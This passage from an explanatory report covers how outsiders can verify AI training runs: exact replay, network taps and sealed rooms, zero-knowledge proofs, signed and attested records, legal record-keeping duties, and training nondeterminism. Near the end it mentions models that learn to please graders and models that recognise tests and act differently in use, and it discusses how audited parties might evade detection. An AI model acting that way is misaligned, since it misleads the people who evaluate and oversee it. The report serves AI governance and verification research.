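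Gensyn also has a commercial interest in showing that its method works. Arun and colleagues developed RepOps for a market in which anyone can rent out computers, from data centres to laptops, and buyers need to check the work of strangers. Gensyn advertised deterministic verification when it began selling a digital token for this network in December 2025. It also runs Delphi, a prediction market that uses what it calls verifiable AI models to decide the outcome of bets. The company therefore has a reason to overstate how much an audit can prove, but it would also have much to lose from a public mismatch, which anyone with a suitable computer can look for.

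Some of its claims go too far. Donaghy and colleagues say that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in the model. An audit can establish which texts the model learned from, but this doesn't show how about 300 million documents affected its behaviour. Ortega and colleagues are more careful about Gensyn's product for finished models. They say that a successful rerun shows which model and inputs produced an output, but not whether the model is correct or a benchmark is well designed.

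### Larger models

Open-1B is far smaller than current commercial models, and small even for an open project. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, presents Marin Snowball, which has 67 billion weights and trained on 10 trillion tokens. Snowball uses only about 2 billion of its weights for each token, but its training took roughly 30 times as much computation as Open-1B's. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

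The larger DeepSeek-V4 model took about 2,500 times as much computation to train as Open-1B, judging by the number of training tokens and the weights used per token. At the speed of Open-1B's replay, one H100 would need about 6,000 years to check every step, and 100,000 auditors with an H100 each would need about three weeks. They would also need more storage, since a checkpoint in Open-1B's formats would take up 16 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for Open-1B.

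Gensyn would also have to extend its method. Open-1B's GPUs split up the data and store the weights in pieces. Larger runs often also divide individual matrix products among GPUs or send tokens to experts on other GPUs, which Open-1B doesn't do. Both techniques add exchanges whose order the software has to control. The released run also ends with pre-training, so it avoids the human ratings and outside tools that make reinforcement learning hard to replay.

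Faster exact arithmetic would make such an audit less expensive, but the developer would still have to give outsiders the training data and the weights. Gensyn could do so because it built Open-1B from public datasets and intended to release the model. Most developers of the largest models keep their training data and weights secret.

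## Sealed records that are checked afterwards

A developer who keeps training data and weights secret can still commit to a record during the run and let an auditor test samples of it later. The auditor then needs a way to test a sample without seeing it. Designs published in 2026 use a sealed room where trusted computers repeat the work, a mathematical proof that the work was correct, or a signature from the platform or chip that did the training. They differ mainly in whom the auditor must trust and whether the computation must be repeatable.

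### Recording now and testing later

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way for rival states to check each other's data centres. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites engineers and security experts to point out its mistakes. It is hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

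The design relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Stock exchanges already use them to keep timed records of their traffic. The auditor installs taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. Each tap hashes all the traffic and sends the auditor only the hashes, while the developer keeps the plain data. The developer also receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sends nothing else.

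A tap this simple cannot detect where one file ends and the next begins, so the developer can supply a manifest showing, for example, which series of hashes covers the answer to a given request. The auditor does not have to trust the manifest, because later tests check it.

At any later time, the auditor can pick some hashes at random. The test takes place in a sealed room inside the data centre:

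1. The developer enters the plain data behind those hashes, the matching part of the manifest, and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
2. Computers in the room hash the data and compare the results with the hashes from the tap.
3. They repeat the declared computation and compare its output with the recorded one.
4. They check the work against the agreed rules, for example whether the model was on a list of approved models.
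5. They compare their verdicts and, if these agree, release a short answer to both sides.

The room contains at least three separate computer systems: one that the developer's side trusts, one that the auditor's side trusts, and one from a third party. Three server racks might be enough. Secret data never leave the building, even in encrypted form, because the room is on site.

Repeating the work at a reasonable speed requires AI chips, which are too complex for a rival state to certify. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple device in control of each chip. The device gives the chip the inputs but not the recorded output, and compares the two outputs itself. A rigged chip could not fake a match, because it would not have the recorded output to copy.

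Cankaya separates recording from evaluation because they require very different machines. A tap handles the developer's secrets continuously and at full network speed, so it should be too simple to reprogram or attack. Judging whether a computation followed the rules takes complicated software that has to change when the rules do, but this software can work slowly and only has to handle samples. The separation also lets auditors recheck old records with better tests, which the developer could not have anticipated when the tap recorded the traffic.

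The taps make it harder for a developer to commit to a fabricated record, because a device outside the developer's control hashes what the machines sent. But the taps cover only the machines that auditors know about, so Cankaya's design, like the 2025 proposals for partial re-running, needs a separate way to keep track of chips.

The design suits the use of finished models better than training. To monitor a model that answers requests, auditors can draw a boundary around a few hundred chips, and the relevant traffic is mostly text. In training, chips throughout the cluster exchange gradients at every step. Auditors would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap its internal links, which carry so much data that Cankaya expects only random sampling of the traffic to be practical. Taps around the whole cluster would miss any checkpoint that stayed inside, and an auditor can't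 replay a sample of training without a checkpoint. One of the draft's example rules would address this by requiring developers to commit to every checkpoint and to the training data used between checkpoints.

### What a mismatch means

A developer who cannot produce data matching a hash fails the test outright. If the data match but the recomputation gives a different output, the cause is uncertain. The developer may have declared the wrong work or settings, but a chip may also have flipped a bit, or the software in the sealed room may have a bug.

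Cankaya doesn't try to make cheating impossible. The design assumes a state that cheats only if it expects to go unnoticed, so random checks deter it as long as

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

A mismatch has few consequences for a state that can blame a malfunction. But if the auditor treated every malfunction as a violation, false alarms would soon wreck the agreement.

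Even rare faults add up when auditors test many samples. If they recompute 3,200 samples a day and a fault spoils one in 10,000, they will see a harmless mismatch about every three days. Nobody knows the real rate for training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) estimates that training a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 would involve between 100 and 1,000 silent corruptions. Meta reported only six incidents, though one incident can involve many errors. The gap between these figures makes it hard to decide how many mismatches an auditor should accept.

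Repeating a failed test on other machines would show whether the fault was in the sealed room. If the mismatch persists, the error is in the developer's record, and the auditor can check that error against the list of faulty machines. Cankaya calls for trials to find out which false alarms are typical, and for an agreed series of investigations that always ends in a finding of error or intent. The draft does not specify the steps of these investigations, partly because they are a political matter.

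This gap matters even more for rules about what a model may be used for, because the design relies on AI inspectors to judge the content of the samples. If an inspector misjudges a harmless text, a bit-for-bit replay will not reveal the mistake.

### The dispute over exact replay

Only the recomputation part of the test depends on repeatable arithmetic. The developer can store the recorded traffic, so comparing it with the tap's hashes works even if the arithmetic can't be repeated. Cankaya wants the recomputation to match exactly, because a tolerance would leave some of the traffic unexplained and might lead the computers in the room to different verdicts.

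Critics of the draft object that a training run can be replayed exactly only if the framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between GPUs, the compiler's automatic tuning, every custom kernel and the data pipeline all behave identically each time. Some operations have no deterministic version, vendors keep some of the code closed, and any update can change the results. They argue that developers would have to freeze their software or keep revalidating it, which would burden honest work as much as forbidden work and encourage developers to move both to unmonitored chips.

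The main evidence against this objection comes from *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, which Cankaya also wrote. It tested models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in number formats from 16 bits down to 4, using unmodified inference software without deterministic settings. Most repeated runs matched bit for bit, and the exceptions came from kernels that unpack compressed weights using atomic additions. One compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave identical results across runs with one kernel but not with another, so a developer could restore repeatability by changing a setting.

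In the experiments, updating CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, from version 12.8 to 12.9 on A100 GPUs left every bit the same, but updating from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. The critics are therefore right that an update can alter results, but an auditor can still replay old work if the developer has kept the version used at the time.

An auditor without the developer's type of GPU can use Cankaya's emulator, which imitates the GPU in software. Its main test at a length of 4,000 tokens compared 71 million intermediate values in one attention block of a small Qwen model and found no differences. However, someone has to adapt the emulator whenever a software update changes the order in which numbers are added.

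If 0.1% of the records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, recomputing 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Cankaya calculates that three server processors could do the plain arithmetic in a day, and that emulation would take at least ten times as much processor time.

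Ten may be far too low for now. At Hawkeye's speed, finishing the job in a day would take nearly 15,000 desktop processors. A sealed room with suitable GPUs would avoid this problem, because a single GPU running at the speed Meta reached with OPT-175B would need about seven hours.

All of these experiments ran inference on finished models. Training adds the backward pass and the exchange of gradients, where atomic additions are still common, and Cankaya tested neither. A training step also combines the work of every GPU in the run, so one irregular kernel can keep the replay of the whole step from matching. The samples are also larger, since a single step of OPT-175B takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than half as many as all 3,200 exchanges together.

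DeepSeek-V4 and Open-1B suggest that a whole training stack can be made reproducible, but their developers had to rewrite kernels to achieve it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much deterministic settings slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. Steps took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with sequences of 8,192, mainly because of attention's backward pass.

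Tensor parallelism would probably increase the overhead. Inside a single machine, the fastest mode of NVIDIA's communication library did not reproduce results exactly for large messages, and the settings that did lost 64% to 89% of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a special program for this exchange but have not built it. For training, the critics are right that exact replay takes deliberate work across the stack, but the measured overhead is much lower than they fear.

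Engineers have started to test parts of such systems. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The pilot uses a statistical method that tolerates small differences in a model's outputs, so it will not settle the dispute over exact replay. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team attacks the verification methods and publishes both the failures and the successes.

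### Proving a step without revealing it

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed room, and Cankaya's draft keeps them in reserve for when they become cheap enough. In such a proof, the developer and auditor agree on a public computation C, with a public input x and a public result y. The developer then proves that they know some private data w for which

C(x, w) = y

without revealing anything else about w. For a training step, w could include the weights and the batch of text, while x and y contain their hashes. The auditor checks a short file and never handles the secrets. A valid proof establishes that the committed data and weights lead to the committed result under the stated procedure but, like a replay, cannot rule out other runs.

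Producing these proofs has taken a great deal of computation, as a review by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues shows. ZKML, an early system, needed about an hour to prove one use of a GPT-2 model with 81 million weights. A later system, zkLLM, proved a forward pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. VeriLoRA extended the method to a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the model, and took about 250 seconds per step for a model of the same size. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a full training run would multiply the computation it requires by about 500,000.

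These systems also lose accuracy because they calculate with whole numbers and must first convert the model to a whole-number approximation. The proof therefore covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPU carried out. That may be acceptable for a single chatbot answer, but an auditor of training wants to know how the actual weights were produced.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only samples of the run, in the GPU's own arithmetic. Their method splits each floating-point number into three whole numbers (its sign, exponent and digits), then checks that the GPU followed the rules for multiplying, adding and rounding. One multiplication and one addition together take about 90 elementary checks.

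Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers a private description of the procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the description. During the run, the GPUs hash six arrays in each layer at every step, while network taps hash the traffic between machines. If the auditor later challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own GPUs and passes the intermediate numbers to the proof program. The program checks that these numbers match the hashes and that randomly chosen entries follow from the inputs.

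The random choice of entries makes the proof affordable. Proving every entry of every matrix product would take roughly 100,000 times as much work. If 1% of the entries in a matrix are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random picks all miss them is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance rises to 1%, and the auditor needs about ten times as many picks for the original certainty.

The proofs can also include a running total of computation. Each step adds to the total, and no valid proof exists once the total passes a limit the developer declared in advance. This could support a claim about the amount of computation without revealing the model's design.

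The table shows the resources that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the proofs to require for a model with 405 billion weights, and how many proofs an auditor might request in a run of 100,000 steps.

| What the developer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of one proof | Number requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
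| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A whole step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of a training budget of $100 million. Most of the coverage comes from the small proofs, because if 1% of the steps were false, ten whole-step proofs would have only about a 10% chance of including a false step. The developer's larger expense would be making the training deterministic, because the repeated step has to reproduce the recorded hashes exactly. Determinism and hashing together would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of the run.

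Apart from the slowdown from deterministic training, these figures are mostly calculated rather than measured. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips, but they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a complete language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, which nobody has yet done, even for a model with a million weights. If it is impossible, they would have to redesign the method.

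Another problem is matching the bytes on the network cables to the arrays they came from. The plan also does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4. So far the paper has given only a plausible plan, although its title says that verification "is possible".

### Records signed by the training platform

A signed record does not require repeatable arithmetic, because the auditor relies on a witness to the run instead of repeating it. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) present a training platform that acts as this witness. It produces a bill of materials for each model, similar to the component lists that some software companies supply with their programs.

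The user uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings, and the platform trains the model. It records hashes of the input files, the settings, the software environment and the use of computing resources, along with hashes of the finished model and its logs. It then signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the record since, and can check whether a given model or dataset is the one listed.

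In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, developers sign statements about their own work, whereas in AIBoMGen the platform that carried out the work signs the record. The platform does not let users run their own code, because that code might do something the record leaves out. This severely limits what they can train. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, using the machine-learning framework TensorFlow.

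Creating the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Larger files would take longer because the platform has to hash all of them, but the time would still be a tiny part of a long run.

The signature shows that the platform's operator vouches for the link between these inputs and this model. An auditor therefore has to trust the operator to run the platform properly and keep the private key safe. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. However, the largest developers often train in data centres they control. If a developer also operated the platform, the signature would add little to the developer's own claim.

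Even with an independent operator, the record has limits. The platform checks that a dataset has the right structure, but not whether its contents are biased or harmful. If training began from an existing model, the record identifies that model but not how it was trained, and Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking several records into a full history to future work. The record also lists the final model but no intermediate checkpoints, so an auditor would have to repeat the whole job to test the platform's account.

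### Records signed by the chip

Hardware attestation shifts much of this trust from the platform's operator to the chip's manufacturer. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains, NVIDIA fuses secret keys into its H100 GPUs during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it can then issue a signed report on its state. A protected part of the machine's main processor verifies the report.

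Such a report can show that a genuine chip is running particular software in a protected environment. It is useful for a claim about training only if the software also records the data and results and the auditor knows what the software does. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe two systems that connect such reports to records of training. AICert links the training settings, hashes of the dataset and the final weights to measurements a security chip takes as the computer starts. It supports fine-tuning within a software package that its developers prepared. Atlas uses protected environments on Intel processors and records each stage of training in a log that nobody can rewrite.

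*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, notes that attestation requires trust in the chip's designer, its manufacturer, and how they manage their keys. That may be acceptable to a business auditing its supplier, but not to a government if the chips come from a rival country, which is why Cankaya's design never relies on attestation signatures alone.

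In principle, attestation could show that a run stayed below a limit on computation or did not use a prohibited dataset. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that versions strong enough for regulators still need research and development. According to the workshop report, current systems are typically impractical for large-scale training and for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

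The workshop's participants saw evidence about training as a direction for future research. They considered it more practical for now to prove which version of a finished model is running. Such proof would help check a claim about training, because an auditor could compare the running model's hash with the hash in a signed training record. If they match, the running model is the one whose training the record describes.

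## What the law requires developers to record

An auditor can test a signed or sealed record of a training run only if the developer made one and kept it. The European Union's AI Act and California's two transparency laws require written descriptions, mostly short, which a developer can write after the run, but they don't require such a record. The European Commission can demand more than these descriptions, but a developer can provide only what it still has.

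### Documentation under the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, in Europe to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give regulators the documents on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the data, the amount of computation and the training time. The list doesn't include logs, checkpoints, random seeds or data order, so an auditor could not replay even one training step from the required documents.

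Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign the Code must show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

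The Code's Model Documentation Form recommends about 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key decisions. Its sample answer describes a model that started from random weights, learned to predict the next word in one pass over a large collection of text, and was then trained on human preferences for ten passes. A similar description of OPT-175B could have been accurate without mentioning any of the restarts and manual changes in Meta's 114-page logbook.

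The figures on the form are coarse too. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the amount of computation to two significant figures. In one of the form's examples, 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, rounding could hide 5 × 10²³ operations, more than Meta used to train OPT-175B. In an example for dataset size, 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, it could hide 500 billion tokens, more than Open-1B's entire training run. Until the Commission sets a common method, developers also choose how to measure computation and describe their choice, so they might differ on whether to count abandoned runs.

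On the form, the developer provides evidence of the model's authenticity "where available", such as a hash of the files it distributes, which could help an auditor who wants an exact check. The hash identifies the finished model but doesn't connect it to a training run. The developer also lists the earlier models it built this one from, but only those already on the market. If a developer trained specialist models, as DeepSeek did for V4, and never released them, they would not belong on that list.

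Signatories promise to keep every version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and to protect it from "unintended alterations". A published hash would also expose deliberate alterations, but the Code does not require one. Companies that build products on the model may see what kinds of data went into it and how the developer cleaned them. Only regulators may see the description of the training process. Article 53 requires every developer to publish a separate summary of the training data.

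Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on its architecture and use, don't have to write the technical documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk" of large-scale harm. An outsider may therefore have all of a model's weights but no official account of its training beyond the data summary.

For models with systemic risk, the Code's Safety and Security chapter also requires developers to send the AI Office a report without being asked, normally by the time of release. The report's description of the training method and data is again "high-level". The chapter is stricter about tests of the finished model. Developers must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and must bring in outside evaluators or justify not doing so. There is no comparable requirement to supply a random sample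 of training steps with the matching checkpoints. If a developer removed dangerous material from the training data as a safety measure, the AI Office can request a detailed description of the filtering, but the Code does not require evidence that would let anyone confirm the material was absent.

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The Commission can probably ask for logs, lists of data or checkpoints to test whether a developer's description of training is true. But a developer cannot hand over checkpoints it has deleted, and neither Annex XI nor the Code specifies which ones to keep.

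If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives examples of the access this can involve, including source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at.

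The regulation does not mention training records. Its list of examples is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that employee-level access covers stored checkpoints and training logs. A developer could object that Article 92 gives access to a model, not to its training history. The wording allows both readings, and an auditor who wants to replay part of a run would need the Commission's reading to prevail.

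Article 101 allows the Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading information supplied through negligence. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay €600 million. The Commission normally has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each investigative measure restarts this period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time the case spends in court, so a signatory that keeps documents for ten years should usually have them for as long as they could matter.

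It is uncertain how often the Commission will check the descriptions. It says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Before enforcement began, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* left open whether the office would request information routinely or only in exceptional cases. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the team for regulation and compliance and 38 in the team for AI safety. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more. The office has also set up a channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best chance of learning about an undocumented training run.

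### What California's laws leave out

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pre-training the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took about a tenth of that, by a common estimate of six operations per weight per token. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, listing the model's release date, languages, intended uses and other basic facts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their risk assessments, and must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks.

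None of these documents has to describe the training run. The five-year retention rule for published documents covers only the passages that a developer has blacked out. Whether a model meets the threshold of 10²⁶ operations depends on how many operations its training used, which these provisions don't require developers to report to anyone. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider, among other points, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

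SB 53 could still make a developer's voluntary commitment to keep training records legally binding. A large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false statements about doing so. If its framework included a commitment to save a checkpoint every 100 steps and publish a hash of each, the developer would be legally required to do both. However, the law does not require such a commitment, and a developer can withdraw one by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

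Critics of California's SB 53 have focused on its lack of checks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law "vague" on accountability because it requires neither independent audits nor traceability. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a similar complaint in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state Attorney General's suspicions. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million. If a false statement had a 5% chance of being discovered, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000.

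*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to verify what companies say. Singer and colleagues argue that this flexibility suits a technology that changes faster than legislation, and note that New York (in its RAISE Act) and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But they say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. For claims about training, the critics have the better case, because the required documents contain nothing that an official, however expert, could compare with the run.

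### Summaries of training data

Since January 2026, California's other law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve categories, such as how the developer acquired the data and whether it includes copyrighted or synthetic material. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) calls the first summaries broad and vague. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, but copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included.

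Orr's main criticism would apply to longer summaries too. Developers improvise many decisions when they assemble a dataset, and each one affects later stages. Documentation written afterwards presents these decisions as an orderly plan. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how their web crawlers choose pages, though research on crawlers suggests they can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources from institutions. A complete list of the collected pages would not reveal the rule that left others out.

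The European form partly addresses this criticism, since it has a field for the reasons behind key training decisions. But the public can't read the answer, and the developer may write it months after the decision. Notes like those in the OPT-175B logbook are better evidence of why someone made a change, because engineers write them before they know how the run will end.

xAI sued to block AB 2013, which requires only summaries, arguing that the law takes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. A law that required complete training transcripts would probably face stronger objections, unless auditors could test the transcripts without taking the data away, as in Cankaya's sealed room.

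| Legal duty | What it reveals about the run | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | A description, with rounded figures for data and computation | Regulators, on request |
| EU report on models with systemic risk | A high-level description, plus raw samples from tests of the finished model | The AI Office |
| EU data summary | A description of the data | The public |
| SB 53 framework and transparency report | Nothing specific | The public |
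| AB 2013 data summary | A description of the data | The public |

These duties don't require developers to keep a log of the run or anything an auditor could replay. They also don't require regulators or auditors to compare the developer's account with the run.

### Audits without a duty to keep records

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which, according to Lawfare, would have made third-party audits mandatory, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to Senator McNerney's office, is voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

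These laws may produce qualified auditors before anyone has to hire them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects more required audits to follow, and that audits work best against a defined set of expectations. Researchers have proposed such expectations for training records, including the rule in Cankaya's draft that developers commit to every checkpoint, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has adopted them. Without such a rule, an auditor who arrives after the run has to work with whatever the developer chose to save.

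### Batch records in drug manufacturing

Drug regulators have long relied on process records, because testing a product often destroys it and a small sample can miss a fault. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, a manufacturer who opens 20 has only a 2% chance of finding a bad one (1 − 0.999²⁰). Rules on good manufacturing practice therefore require a record for every batch. In the United States, workers must document each significant step as they perform it, including who did the work and who checked it. Manufacturers also keep reserve samples for retesting if a problem appears later.

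These records are credible for several reasons. Government inspectors visit factories, where they can compare the paperwork with the equipment and question the staff. Manufacturers can be penalized even if nobody finds a fault in a drug, because US law counts it as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice. Manufacturers also have to validate the process before selling a product, typically by making several full-scale batches and showing that each meets the specification.

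AI developers could match some of this easily. Training software already records events as they happen, and developers could publish a hash at every step, as Gensyn did for Open-1B. Stored checkpoints would serve as reserve samples. The European Commission could inspect records, and it can impose fines or have a model withdrawn. However, it has no programme of routine inspections for training runs like the ones for drug factories.

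Repeated batches are much harder for AI developers to match. A developer usually trains a large model once, and the next model has different data, settings and often a different design, so there is no series of similar runs to show that the process gives consistent results. The retraining of OLMo 3 at Google came close to a second batch, but a company is unlikely to spend that much on a commercial model just to validate its methods. An exact replay produces the same model again, so it doesn't show how much a fresh run would vary. It does allow a stricter test of the record than any drug inspector can carry out, because a factory cannot remake last year's batch molecule for molecule to check the paperwork.

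## What a verified history says about the finished model

A drug inspector who accepts a batch record can conclude something about the vials because the manufacturer has already shown that the process gives the same product each time. Suppose an AI developer's training record has no gaps, every step replays exactly, and the run ends at the weights now in use. The auditor then knows what the developer did, but still has to work out what that kind of training does to a model.

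### The argument from the training process

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, gave a well-known version of the argument in a 2021 post, *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* He asks anyone proposing a way to train a safe model to write a "training story" in two parts. The training goal describes the kind of algorithm the model should learn and why it would be safe. The training rationale explains why training would produce that kind of algorithm rather than another.

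The rationale is needed because different algorithms can do equally well in training. A model trained to answer medical questions might learn to give the answers that the evidence supports, or the answers that its graders tend to approve. If the graders are well informed, the two are hard to tell apart. Testing the finished model has the same weakness because it also measures only the answers, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in use.

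A rationale can rely on constraints, which every model the training produces must satisfy, and on nudges, which only make some algorithms more likely than others. *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* reproduces a passage from Hubinger's post in which developers examine the model's internals during training, mostly to verify that a nudge was strong enough, and stop if they find that the model has started to pursue goals. An auditor with the checkpoints could repeat these examinations later, perhaps with better tools.

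The whole argument has three steps:

1. The developer followed a certain recipe.
2. Training with that recipe gives models with a certain property.
3. A model with that property is safe.

Logs, replays, proofs and signatures support claims about how a model was trained, but not the inference from its training to its properties. The main objection is to that inference, because a recipe usually leaves the starting weights, the data order and the rounding to chance, and so does not determine the model. If 90% of the runs that follow a recipe produce a model with the desired property, a true record of the recipe justifies 90% confidence that the finished model has it, however exact the record is. An exact replay establishes which of the possible models the run produced, but not whether that model has the property.

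### One changed bit

Researchers have measured how much models from one recipe differ by repeating training with only a tiny change. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier with deterministic software. They changed one starting weight by the smallest amount its 32-bit format allows, less than a billionth, and trained again. After three passes through the data, one model classified 41% of the test pictures correctly and the other 31%. By the end of training, both had reached 90%.

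Summers and Dinneen repeated this with 100 random one-bit changes, and ran similar tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, isolated rounding noise by fixing every random seed, so that only the order in which the GPU added numbers could vary. The first four rows of the table come from Summers and Dinneen, and the last two come from Zhuang's group.

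| Model | What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Predictions on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, 10 classes | One bit of one weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |
| ResNet-14, 10 classes | Everything normally left to chance | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | One bit of one weight | 0.09 points | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Everything normally left to chance | 0.10 points | 20.7% |
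| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Rounding noise | 0.05 points | 14.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Random seeds, with deterministic software | 0.10 points | 14.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes between training runs, but individual predictions change a great deal. Each ResNet-14 model gets about 1,000 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong, and another model may get up to half of these right. Rounding noise alone causes nearly as much disagreement between models as new random seeds.

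Training runs diverge because of the way networks learn, and rounding only triggers the divergence. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a single-layer model, no prediction changed, but adding one more layer made training unstable. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that the divergence disappears without a trigger. With all other sources of randomness fixed, repeated runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps.

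Stable overall accuracy can hide large changes for small groups. Zhuang and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of celebrities, letting both the random seeds and the rounding vary between runs. Its accuracy on older people varied up to 3.3 times as much as its overall accuracy, and its rate of missed cases among men varied up to 4.6 times as much as the overall rate. Both groups had few examples of the feature that the model had to detect. The situations that matter most for safety may be just as rare in a language model's training data. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that deterministic tools are critical for AI safety, but determinism only ensures that every run produces the same model, which may still do badly on older people.

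Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, investigated when training is most sensitive. They stopped a deterministic run at a chosen point, copied the network, altered one copy slightly and trained both on identical data. To compare the final weights w and w′, they moved in a straight line from one to the other and measured how far the loss L rose above the value expected from the two ends:

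barrier = largest value of L(αw + (1 − α)w′) − αL(w) − (1 − α)L(w′), for α between 0 and 1

If the barrier is zero, the two models are variants of one solution. A high barrier means that training found two different solutions.

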